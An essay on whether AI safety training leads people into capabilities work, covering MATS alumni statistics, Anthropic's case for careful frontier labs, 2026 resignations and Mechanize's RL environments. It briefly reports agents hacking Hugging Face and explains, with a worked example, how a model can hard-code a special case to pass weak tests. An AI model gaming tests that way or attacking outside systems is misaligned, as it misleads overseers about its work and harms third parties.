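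MATS later corrected the report to say that three alumni had chosen that answer. Two had replied in September 2024, too late to be included in the statistics. One of the three worked on "alignment and pretraining" at Anthropic, and another worked on Anthropic's pretraining team (pretraining is the first stage of training). The third was helping "AI safety-boosting startups" at a business incubator, which hardly sounds like capabilities work. With so few people, one person's interpretation of the question can change the result by half.

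More recent figures cover more people in less detail. In its call for applicants for summer 2026, MATS reported that it had trained 446 fellows. About 80 per cent of alumni were working directly on AI safety or security, and around 10 per cent had co-founded AI safety start-ups. A later notice from MATS limits both figures to people who finished before 2025, which is sensible because recent fellows have had little time to find a job or start a company. But MATS doesn't give a response rate for these figures or report what share of alumni work on capabilities.

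MATS also decides for itself what counts as a safety start-up. Apollo Research and Timaeus, which studies how neural networks develop during training, are easy to classify. Theorem, also on the list, works on proving that AI-written software is correct. This could prevent dangerous bugs, but it could also make AI coding tools more valuable to the companies that sell them. A critic could fairly question whether a few of the start-ups belong on the list, though none that MATS names is as clear a case of speeding up AI as Calaveras or Mechanize.

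A survey from the third quarter of 2025 drew 123 responses, or about 28 per cent if it went to all 446 fellows. In an analysis of the results, MATS warns that engaged and successful people are more likely to answer, and suggests reading the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact. The employer figures are also hard to use. The analysis puts 90 per cent or more of most recent cohorts at AI safety organisations and at least two-thirds of the same cohorts at frontier labs, while its summary gives a safety share of 50 to 80 per cent or more. Perhaps many respondents work on safety teams inside the labs and ticked both boxes. These figures do not show what share of fellows work on capabilities.

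Some people's career paths also take longer to become clear. In 2024 MATS kept 36 scholars on for an extension. MATS found that within five months of finishing, 61 per cent were working full-time on AI safety and 22 per cent were doing some safety-related work. But 17 per cent had no job yet, and 6 per cent were building skills at companies outside the field. People in the last group may be preparing for safety jobs or may have left for good, and it takes a few years to find out which.

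Other programmes publish much less. BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses about AI and its risks, has more than 10,000 alumni and advertises that a quarter of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, points out that BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role or say how many people the figure covers. The figure might include graduates who train models at Anthropic, since some people would consider that work impactful.

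BlueDot has a better figure for its 2022 alignment course. The organisers looked up all 342 participants online and also surveyed them. They found 123 working roughly full-time on AI safety in 2024, up from 18 when the course began. Looking everyone up avoids most of the bias that comes from people not answering surveys. But the organisers did not report how many of the other 219 went into capabilities work, and many presumably went back to what they were doing before.

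Thomas-Walters, a specialist in evaluation, checked 17 programmes. Only two published a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none compared its alumni with similar applicants it had rejected. LASR Labs, a London research programme, gave its figure of 90 per cent of alumni working in AI safety or security only in recruitment posts. The Talos Fellowship, for people going into European AI policy, gave its figure of 58 out of 83 alumni only in an appeal for donations. In response to the review, ML4Good published its own assessment, with a response rate and an estimate for people who had not replied. MATS said an updated analysis was coming.

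### Working out a rate

MATS's 2024 survey is the only one of these that gives a sample, a response rate and a count of people in capabilities work. The 72 respondents were 46 per cent of alumni, so there were about 157 alumni, of whom about 85 did not answer. One respondent, or 1.4 per cent, was in capabilities work. The same rate among all alumni would be about two people.

This assumes that the people who didn't answer were like the people who did. The overall rate is the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by size:

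overall rate = 0.46 × (rate among respondents) + 0.54 × (rate among non-respondents)

The second group is larger, so its unknown rate matters more than the known one.

| Assumed share of non-respondents in capabilities work | Share of all alumni |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6% |
| 1.4%, the same as respondents | 1.4% |
| 5% | About 3% |
| 10% | About 6% |
| 20% | About 11% |

The rate was probably higher among non-respondents. Someone who has gone to train bigger models at a frontier lab may not want to tell a safety programme about it, or may have lost interest in the programme's emails. The two late replies also suggest a higher rate, because people who answer late often resemble people who never answer. Adding both to the survey gives three capabilities workers among 74 people, or 4 per cent. This is not a proper estimate, since other people may have replied late and given different answers,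 but it shows that two replies are enough to roughly triple the rate.

Luck also matters. If every alumnus had a 5 per cent chance of going into capabilities work, a group of 72 would include at most one such person about 12 per cent of the time.

Two other figures suggest that 1.4 per cent is too low. In a rough count of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes, including MATS, about 30 (4.5 per cent) work at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Some of those jobs may not involve making models more capable, but the count also leaves out people at companies like Calaveras. MATS's longer-run career data show about eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job, so if 80 per cent work in safety, about 10 per cent work in capabilities. For the 2024 survey figure to be 10 per cent with non-respondents included, about 17 per cent of them would have had to be doing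 capabilities work, which is high but not absurd. The two sources also cover different years, and more alumni may have moved into capabilities work since 2024.

A fair guess is that 3 to 10 per cent of MATS alumni do capabilities work. A figure much above 20 per cent would be hard to defend for those who finished before 2025, because about 80 per cent of them work in safety or security. This upper limit assumes that MATS tracked down nearly everyone and that safety researchers at frontier labs count as working in safety.

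Starting a capabilities company is far rarer than taking a job at one. Calaveras's chief executive is the only fairly clear example among MATS's 446 fellows, a rate of about 0.2 per cent. Small companies are easy to miss, so the true number may well be higher, but even four more founders would raise the rate to only about 1 per cent. By comparison, if MATS's figure of 10 per cent holds for all its fellows, about 45 of them have co-founded safety start-ups. Surveys also miss people who start companies later. The future head of Calaveras was working at Magic in early 2024, so even a survey that everybody answered then would have recorded an employee.

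### Why the move looks commoner than it is

People who follow AI often hear about Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Mechanize, but seldom about a researcher who finished a fellowship and spent the next three years on interpretability. Capabilities companies raise far more money than safety groups, and people find it interesting when someone seems to have changed sides.

Uneven press coverage can make the move look much more common than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people complete safety fellowships. Five of them start capabilities companies and 100 start safety organisations. Journalists write about four of the five capabilities founders but only five of the 100 safety founders. A reader who knows of these nine founders might conclude that nearly half of all founders go into capabilities. The true share is five out of 105, or about 5 per cent, and one in 200 of the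 fellows made the move.

In *Ilya Sutskever is starting Safe Superintelligence Inc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter asked "Is this a disturbing pattern?" about engineers who leave an AI organisation unhappy and start another that they say will be safer. The pattern may well be real among the few dozen people who can raise a billion dollars on their reputation, but a handful of famous cases is little evidence about the thousands of people who take a course or a fellowship.

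Most MATS alumni are early in their careers, so their rate is a poor guide to what senior staff do. Anthropic's founders had led research at OpenAI before they left, and no survey of former fellows would have predicted their departure. Mechanize's three founders all came from Epoch AI, which is small enough that they made up a noticeable share of its staff. The rate could therefore be low among junior researchers but much higher among the senior people whose companies matter most.

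More fellows may soon start companies of some kind, because training programmes have begun to encourage it. In autumn 2026 MATS added a track called Founding & Field-Building to its fellowship. The track's first fellows were due to finish on 4 December 2026, so it is too early to know what they will found.

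## The view that careful people should build frontier AI themselves

The usual defence of Anthropic is that powerful AI will be less dangerous if careful people are among those who build it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out this case at length in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He thinks the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrict their models, and he rejects the comparison of AI development to a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. A company that does this work well, and gets others to do it too, could therefore leave the world safer than if it had never existed.

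This is an ambitious claim about Anthropic's counterfactual effect. A lab could behave better than every one of its rivals and still make the world more dangerous by adding to the race. The argument that Anthropic has avoided this has roughly four premises:

1. Many companies and countries can build powerful AI, so it will arrive whether or not careful people build it.
2. Useful safety research needs frontier models, so it needs an organisation that trains them and puts safety first.
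3. A careful developer can set standards that its rivals will copy.
4. Selling AI pays for the research and gives the company a voice in policy.

### Whether powerful AI will arrive anyway

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued that the computation used to train the largest models had been growing tenfold a year, and that more computation reliably made models better. Training still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so there was plenty of room for this growth to continue. Anthropic wrote that it might prefer AI to advance over centuries, but that it had to prepare for what it expected to happen. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) adds that declining to build AI may leave it to authoritarian governments.

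The premise is hard to dispute in its narrow form, which is that Google, OpenAI and several Chinese companies would keep building powerful AI if Anthropic closed tomorrow. But people often use it to make the stronger claim that nobody can do much about how fast AI arrives, and Amodei himself doesn't believe that. He calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", yet he wants companies and governments to slow down, and he thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. Many of his peers agree. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI. If so many of the people building AI would rather go slower, it is moving this fast partly because they have failed to coordinate.

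### Whether safety research needs frontier models

Anthropic called the need to do safety research on large models a major reason for its existence. In 2023 it argued that the most serious dangers might appear only in models close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One example was Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles with less need for human ratings. Anthropic also argued that researchers had to see how their methods changed as models grew, and that if large models were very dangerous, only experiments on them could prove it. It admitted that this created a difficult trade-off, since research meant to make AI safe could hasten the arrival of dangerous systems.

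Amodei's September essay supports the premise, but somewhat awkwardly. He argues that slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense, because trying to fix the alignment of models that weak was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, safety research depends heavily on how capable the models are. But then the frontier models of 2023 were less useful for studying alignment than one would hope, given that Anthropic was training such models partly to study them.

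In 2026 a forum writer tested the premise on 521 safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, taken from three yearly reviews of the field. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored how far each one's main result depended on frontier models. A score of 1 meant the result needed no experiments on AI models, and a 2 meant weaker models were enough. A 3 meant stronger models clearly helped, although weaker ones also showed the main result. A 4 meant the work could not have reached its result without a frontier model.

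The AI model could score 477 of the 521. Of these, 12.4 per cent got a 1, 52.0 per cent a 2 and 32.9 per cent a 3. Just 13 papers, or 2.7 per cent, got a 4. The answer varied a lot between research areas:

| Research area | Dependence on frontier models |
|---|---|
| Evaluations and benchmarks | Median score 3; 62.5% scored 3 |
| Control and monitoring | 8.9% scored 4, the highest share of any area |
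| Interpretability | Median score 2; 86.5% scored 1 or 2 |
| Theory and agent foundations (the mathematics of goal-directed systems) | Median score 1; all 43 papers scored 1 or 2 |

To test whether a company can supervise a model that is trying to evade its controls, researchers need a model capable enough to try. They can prove mathematical results about rewards without using a model.

Some of the results favour Anthropic. Among the most cited quarter of papers, 7.3 per cent scored 4 and nearly half scored 3. Frontier labs contributed to 36 per cent of the papers whose authors' employers were known, but to 52 per cent of the highly cited ones. Stronger models therefore seem to help with influential work, though the labs' fame may also attract citations.

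The writer warns that all of this is descriptive and cannot show that progress in capabilities caused progress in safety. The scores are also rough. The writer checked ten papers by hand and agreed with the AI model on only five, although every disagreement was by a single point and none involved a score of 4. The finding that 4s are rare seems more reliable, because only 5 per cent of a sample of 100 received a 4 even under a scoring guide written to favour Anthropic's side. A bigger problem is that the reviews could not include unpublished work inside the labs, where researchers probably depend most on the newest models.

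Even so, the strong form of the premise looks wrong, and the first premise weakens it further, because if other companies are going to build frontier models anyway, safety researchers can often study those. Of 330 papers for which the writer could identify the kind of models used, only 1.8 per cent relied solely on a company's internal models. A careful lab is more useful for work that outsiders can't do, such as finding a danger before release and changing how the next model is trained, though counting papers doesn't test this. Anthropic also made this point in 2023, when it said that somebody had to put safety research into real systems quickly.

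### Whether rivals copy good practice

Amodei calls the third premise the "race to the top", meaning that a company can make safety something its rivals have to compete on. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since labs compete fiercely for staff, but outsiders can hardly check private conversations about job offers.

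The best public example is the safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out what protections it will need before it builds or releases more dangerous models. Anthropic announced in March 2023 that it planned to make commitments of this kind, and published them that September as its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework the following May. The timing fits Amodei's account, but METR was also urging developers to adopt such policies, so Anthropic deserves only part of the credit.

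Anthropic later weakened the most demanding part of its own policy. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that the company had removed a pledge to stop developing its models if it failed to control their risks. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Shaya Zarkesh cites the change as an example of competition weakening safety policies. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a team that built internal research infrastructure, and left in about August 2026.

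There is a reasonable case for dropping the pledge to stop. If rivals would carry on regardless, a company that stopped alone might lose its influence and make little difference to the danger. But a promise to stop matters most when stopping is expensive, and Anthropic gave up a promise that covered that situation. Amodei still writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but this leaves the decision to the judgement of a company with a great deal of money at stake.

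In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators, such as METR's staff, the kind of access employees have, and it has since begun working with some. A White House accord then recommended similar steps for the whole industry. It's too early to know whether rivals will give evaluators similar access.

Good examples can also come from elsewhere. Zarkesh praises OpenAI for publishing figures on how well its underlying models predict text. Labs normally keep these figures private, and sharing them could help labs agree on a way to slow down. A careful company may not have to lead the field to influence others by example. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front.

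### What commercial success buys

Amodei puts the fourth premise less directly than the others. He describes a "middle way" in which Anthropic shows that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. But a frontier lab clearly needs more money than donors could have supplied for long. OpenAI's projected research computing bill for 2026 was more than 90 times the total of Coefficient Giving's grants since January 2024 to groups preparing for very powerful AI.

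They can support other kinds of safety work, and so can governments. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind modern AI, founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it in October 2026, which is a large sum for a safety organisation but very little compared with a frontier lab's budget. The money argument is therefore strong if the second premise is true, but much weaker for research that doesn't need a frontier model.

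Running a frontier lab has led people to listen to Amodei. He, Sam Altman and Bengio all spoke to the United Nations Security Council about AI in the autumn of 2026. Bengio doesn't run a frontier lab, and he thought their speeches were very similar to his own. But few safety researchers are as famous as Bengio, and a lab can back its advice with experience of its own systems. Amodei's November essay proposes laws on risk assessment, audits, embedded evaluators and the pace of AI development, along with limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. He says Anthropic has begun to follow some of these proposals voluntarily.

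Whether the company's influence makes policy safer depends on what it asks for. One of Anthropic's draft bills was leaked in the autumn. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought it was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Zarkesh expects every lab's views on regulation to lean somewhat towards its own competitive interests. That seems right, so politicians should not treat the careful lab as a neutral adviser.

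### Whether care is enough

Even if all four premises are true, the argument could fail if the alignment problem is too hard. In 2023, Anthropic described an optimistic scenario in which existing methods largely work, an intermediate one in which safety takes a great deal of science and engineering, and a pessimistic one in which nobody can control a system much more capable than people. In the pessimistic scenario, the company saw its job as collecting evidence of the danger and sounding the alarm so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. It warned that this scenario might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems existed.

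So Anthropic's strategy makes most sense if the problem is hard but careful engineers can solve it. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, similarly says that Anthropic looks great if its approach can solve the problems, but that things look grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond what it can solve. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei has explained why care matters, but that doesn't show that care will be enough.

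### Whether Anthropic speeds up the race

Matuschak, an early critic of Anthropic's 2023 statement, objected in notes titled *Anthropic* that the founders, funders and employees would all face enormous incentives to go faster. The company had not explained, Matuschak wrote, why it would resist those incentives or how its actions would affect other labs.

Anthropic was fairly cautious at the time. It trained the first version of its Claude model in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research first, and began to release it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It generally kept its capabilities research unpublished to avoid speeding up the field. By November 2026 it was releasing models that set records. According to Zarkesh, the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then wanted to stay near the frontier without accelerating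 it, and finally came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable.

Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has sped up the race considerably, both by improving the best models and by pushing OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement. It has also helped Chinese developers, who can train their own models on a strong model's answers, a technique called distillation. Zarkesh adds that Anthropic has to distrust everyone else who might lead the race in order to justify leading it. The more generously its staff think of OpenAI, the harder they find it to defend their own work, which makes them slow to cooperate.

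In reply, Amodei grants the central point, writing that a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall. Some recent evidence supports this. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports a delay to the company's training. Zarkesh, who gives Anthropic considerable credit for the delay, says the company has also moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety.

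These sacrifices are real, but they don't settle whether Anthropic has done more good than harm. By building very good models, the company both gains influence over safety and adds to the pressure on its rivals. Answering the question would require comparing these two effects, and neither Amodei nor Zarkesh measures either one. Zarkesh saw the company from inside and had little obvious reason to attack it, so the letter is worth taking seriously, but it is one former employee's judgement of a very large question.

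### The resignations of 2026

Several people left Anthropic in 2026 and warned about AI, but their reasons differed. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards work, resigned on 9 February. NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026) describes a letter about a series of interconnected crises, of which AI was only one. Commentators suspected that compromises on safety prompted his resignation, but such a broad letter is weak evidence about Anthropic.

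Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety because falling behind would hurt them too much. Benton was worried by a recent incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and thought Anthropic had avoided anything as severe partly by luck.

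Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September got the most attention. He had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic Was Meant to Be the More Responsible AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that he had moved to Anthropic earlier that year because he expected it to develop AI more safely. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before his equity would have vested, giving up a large possible gain.

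Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI did not grasp how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic did, but believed that no one else would act responsibly and so they had to win the race. This is close to the argument for a careful lab, which Coxon no longer believed. He called the race a "hubristic gamble" and argued that anyone who rushes to solve alignment should first be extraordinarily confident that no better course is available. He thought recent incidents had made agreements between American labs more likely, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models.

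Two of his former colleagues replied publicly and mostly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent. He said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that senior employees were the most worried, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

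A few resignations are usually poor evidence about a company, because the unhappiest people are the most likely to leave. These replies are stronger evidence because they came from people who had stayed. They show little disagreement about the danger, but there is a dispute over whether a careful person should keep building AI while trying to arrange a slowdown, or stop first. In his September essay, Amodei argues for continuing, with embedded evaluators and coordination between companies and governments to set a safer pace.

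The evidence that commercial pressure has changed Anthropic's aims is mixed. When Coxon left, the company was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and it had already dropped its pledge to halt. But a company that cared only about money would probably not delay its next big model. The founders' aims may be much the same as in 2021, but they will now accept greater risks to keep up.

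### Bengio's call to leave

On 8 October Bengio addressed an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), he argued that the companies' safety efforts were not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the goal of releasing the next model. He rejected the argument that each company, or the United States, had to reach recursive self-improvement first because nobody else could be trusted with it. He thought none of them was prepared to build AI safely.

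Bengio also admitted that for years he had played down warnings about AI because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He suspected that people at the labs were now doing the same. In his letter he asked them to leave the labs and to join LawZero or groups like it, which he said lacked time "and people like you". He therefore had an interest in persuading them, though that doesn't make him wrong.

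The main reply, which Bengio partly concedes, is that people inside the labs have far more information and resources than the public and can use them to do good. Some of the work also exists only inside the labs. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced a move from the safety community's largest funder to a job helping to design Claude's character. If everyone who puts safety first resigned, Anthropic would presumably still train Claude, and people who cared less about safety would decide how it behaved.

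This reply works better for some jobs than for others. When a pretraining researcher like Coxon leaves, the lab loses some of its ability to make models more powerful, but when a safety researcher leaves, it may lose one of the few people able to catch a dangerous flaw. Bengio would answer that safety staff also help keep the company going by making its models easier to sell and its strategy easier to defend. That is probably true of some of them, so it makes sense to ask what a particular team does before telling its members to quit. A researcher who can move to an outside evaluator with real access, as Benton hoped to do at METR, may be able to watch the labs closely without working for one.

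## Mechanize and the view that faster AI is good

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who founded Mechanize, think critics greatly exaggerate the danger of AI and that its benefits would be enormous, so the sooner it can do all work, the better. Amodei, by contrast, defends Anthropic by saying AI is dangerous enough that careful people should build it. Jaime Sevilla, who stayed at Epoch AI as its director, agrees with much of the Mechanize founders' view, though he worries about some things they seldom discuss.

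### What Epoch AI did before the split

Besiroglu founded Epoch AI with Sevilla and several others. Much of its early research measured the inputs to AI models, such as data and computing power. Its researchers found that the computing power used to train leading models had doubled about every six months since around 2010. Some of the staff then turned to economics. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the arguments about whether AI that could replace human labour would make the economy grow ten times as fast as it does today, and concluded that this was plausible but that nobody should be very confident of it.

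People with opposite aims found Epoch AI's research useful. Sevilla has pointed out that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two widely read forecasts of very fast and dangerous progress, rely heavily on it, although he disagrees with both. A frontier lab could use the trends Epoch AI documents to plan its next model.

Most of the money came from Coefficient Giving, which funds this kind of work because it worries about AI risk. Epoch AI also appealed for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2023, to cover its costs until September 2025, and was still advertising jobs there in December 2024. It offered research on AI trends and delivered it, though a donor could easily have taken it for a safety organisation. Sevilla says he helped start Epoch AI to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and became more sceptical of the risks as he learned more.

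### OpenAI's money and FrontierMath

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024. The benchmark contained hundreds of unpublished problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. The best models of the time solved fewer than 2 per cent. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 per cent. Epoch AI revealed only around then that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

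In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch AI complained on LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for its FrontierMath benchmark had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Besiroglu admitted in a reply that Epoch AI had made a mistake. Its agreement with OpenAI had kept it from disclosing the partnership until about the time of the o3 announcement, and he thought it should have bargained harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI was keeping back a separate set to check OpenAI's results independently.

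The secrecy was wrong, because the mathematicians were deciding whether to contribute without knowing a fact that many of them would have cared about. The evidence that OpenAI cheated is much weaker. When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored only about 10 per cent, but OpenAI's earlier test had used a different version with more computing power, and the set of problems had changed. A lab can also use a benchmark for capabilities work without training on it, by comparing two training methods on a hard private test and keeping the better one.

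### From launch to the Google deal

About three months after that dispute, the three researchers announced Mechanize. Barnett had already left Epoch AI, while Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay another month or so. Epoch AI publicly wished them luck, but some people in the safety community accused them of betrayal.

Barnett and colleagues planned to simulate everything people do at their jobs, including long tasks with no clear measure of success, working with coworkers, and changing plans when something goes wrong. Dyos reports that they measured their market by the world's total wages, about $60 trillion a year, of which American workers earn about $18 trillion. Besiroglu said the company would begin with white-collar work.

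Mechanize's business was narrower. It describes itself as a software company that sells RL environments to "the leading AI labs" and does not train its own models. In these environments, its customers' models practise adding features to a program, reorganising its code and finding bugs. Dina explains that the company started with software because code can be graded. Competitors built environments for other office jobs. Fortune (2026) reports that Deeptune, a start-up that Mercor later bought, raised $43 million in March 2026 to build environments that imitate the work of accountants and customer support staff.

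Mechanize raised far less. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* records that Marco Mascorro, Adam D'Angelo and Devendra Chaplot invested $9.1 million in a round on 24 April 2026. The valuation was $500 million including the new money, so they got less than 2 per cent of the company. The backers listed on Mechanize's website include the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe.

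Outsiders have little evidence of how good the product is. Mechanize names no customers on its website and has not shown how much its tasks improved any lab's model. The best evidence is that Google wanted to pay more than $1.5 billion, three times the April valuation, when people generally thought its coding agents were worse than Anthropic's and OpenAI's. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) describes a deal in which Google would hire some of the staff and license the technology non-exclusively, so Mechanize could keep selling to Google's rivals.

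More than ten engineers joined Google DeepMind along with Besiroglu, according to a Business Insider report relayed by 新浪网. They mostly work on mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final tuning of a model. Guive Assadi became chief executive of what remained of Mechanize. Such deals give a large company the people and technology it wants without the antitrust review that a full takeover would bring. The $1.5 billion price is less certain than the deal itself, because it comes from reports of the talks.

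### How an RL environment improves a model

Suppose a task builder wants to make a model better at fixing the code of online shops. The builder adds a bug to the working code of a small shop, so that it applies a discount twice if the customer reloads the checkout page. In a prompt written like a note from a colleague, the builder tells the model that a customer with the code SPRING10 paid too little, and asks it to find out why and fix it.

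The model works in a sandbox, a copy of the shop on a computer that cannot reach anything outside. It can read and change files and run the program, but it has no access to the 20 tests that the grader will run at the end. The model makes eight attempts, which differ because its output is partly random. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if the repaired shop passes every test, and 0 otherwise.

| Attempts | What the model did | Hidden tests passed | Reward | Reward minus average |
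|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Made the shop record each discount only once | 20 of 20 | 1 | +0.75 |
| 3 | Corrected the price on the page but not the charge | 13 of 20 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2 | Broke the checkout | 6 of 20 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1 | Added a special rule for SPRING10 | 14 of 20 | 0 | −0.25 |

The average reward is 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25. The developer subtracts this from each attempt's reward to see which attempts did better than usual, and then adjusts the model's weights. In a simple version of the method, the rule for each attempt is:

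change in weights = step size × (reward − average reward) × (direction that makes the attempt more likely)

The developer adds up the changes from all eight attempts. The model becomes more likely to write what it wrote in the two successful attempts, and slightly less likely to write what it wrote in the other six. If it had passed all eight times, every difference would have been 0 and the weights would not have changed.

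One update might raise the model's chance of fixing this bug only from 25 to 25.5 per cent. But the lab repeats the process with thousands of tasks, and the model learns habits that help with many of them, such as finding where a program stores a number before changing how the page displays it. Eventually its pass rate on bugs it wasn't trained on might rise from 25 to 60 per cent.

The tests have to vary to catch cheats like the special rule for SPRING10. If the grader had tried only that code, the cheat would have passed, and the average reward would have risen to 3 ÷ 8, or 0.375. The cheat and the two real repairs would each have counted for +0.625, so the developer would have trained the model to cheat as strongly as to repair the shop.

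Learning this way uses a lot of computing power. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a model in pretraining can learn from every token, but in reinforcement learning it may have to produce thousands or even millions of tokens before it gets a signal showing whether it succeeded. If each attempt at the shop took 30,000 tokens, eight attempts would take 240,000 tokens and produce eight yes-or-no results.

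*Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) argues for better tasks. It compares a small number of handmade tasks with a large number that a program generates cheaply. The cheap ones tend to resemble each other and give weaker signals about what the model did well. Mechanize's founders sold the handmade kind, so they had a reason to prefer it, but their reasoning holds up, because saving money on a task makes little sense if a lab spends much more on running it than on making it.

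### What forecasters and benchmark makers bring to the trade

Someone who has built a benchmark already knows much of how to build an RL environment. Like an RL environment, FrontierMath needed problems that were very hard for a model but had answers that a computer could check and a model could not easily guess. *Software Engineering Intern*, a Mechanize job advert, lists thinking of a task, building its grader and running frontier models against it as part of the work. Epoch AI's staff had done similar work to measure models.

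They also knew how easily a small test can mislead. A model that passes a task 25 per cent of the time will fail eight attempts in a row about 10 per cent of the time (0.75⁸), and a careless builder might then discard the task as impossible.

Forecasting helps a supplier decide what to build, because it has to guess which abilities labs will be short of in six months or a year. The founders had spent years on such questions. Welcome to the Jungle also lists a research post at MIT for Besiroglu.

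Some skills from benchmarking and forecasting AI don't carry over to building RL environments. An RL environment is useful only once someone trains a model on it, whereas a benchmark is most informative when developers keep it out of training. Someone can also know how fast AI is improving without knowing how to imitate a big company's messy code or sell the result to Google.

### Ordinary work or geniuses in a data centre

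The founders' main economic claim is that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs. Barnett and colleagues contrast this with "geniuses in a data center", a phrase that echoes Amodei's vision of AI as a country of brilliant researchers. Researchers earn only a small part of the world's wages, and a discovery does little good until other people build, test and deliver something based on it. If the founders are right, AI that did every job moderately well would be worth more than AI that excelled only at science. They applied the idea to medicine in the essay *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*.

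This is a reasonable account of where the money is, but it is less reassuring about safety than it sounds. To automate the whole economy, a company has to automate AI research too, and Mechanize started with software engineering, the ordinary job most useful to people who build AI. It is hard to see how anyone could make cheap artificial workers for every office and keep other people from using them to develop much more powerful systems. The founders usually answer that AI research also needs computing power for experiments, which will limit how much it speeds up when machines do the research. That may well keep progress from accelerating very suddenly, but it doesn't make broad automation a separate and safer path.

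Their method also may not extend to so many jobs. If each environment mostly teaches the skill it was built for, somebody has to make new ones for auditors, paralegals, hotel managers and thousands of other occupations. The founders expect training on a large enough variety of tasks to produce general ability, much as training on an enormous range of text let GPT-3 do tasks that nobody had prepared it for. They call this "the upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL". Mechanize had mostly worked on coding by the time Google hired its staff, so its record provides little evidence about whether they are right.

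### Whether technology's course is fixed

In *The future of AI is already written*, another essay from 2025, the founders argue that people have much less control over technology than they think. They say that inventions tend to appear once the necessary conditions exist, often in several places at once, and that countries and companies that refuse a very useful technology fall behind those that adopt it. They describe humanity as "like a roaring stream flowing into a valley" and argue that anyone who tries to steer it only delays the outcome.

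The founders apply this to the call by many economists and technologists for AI developers to build tools that help workers instead of machines that replace them. Drago's *Technocalvinism* quotes the founders as saying that innovation "often appears as a series of branching choices". They think this appearance is misleading. In their view, if somebody will automate every job anyway, a company that builds only helpful tools leaves the business to others.

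Drago, who co-founded the start-up Workshop Labs, disagrees and thinks developers can still choose which technologies to advance first. That seems right, at least within limits. Once generators existed, nobody could have stopped electric light from eventually spreading, but governments decided who got it first, what it cost and which wiring was legal. People affected by AI will care a great deal about similar decisions.

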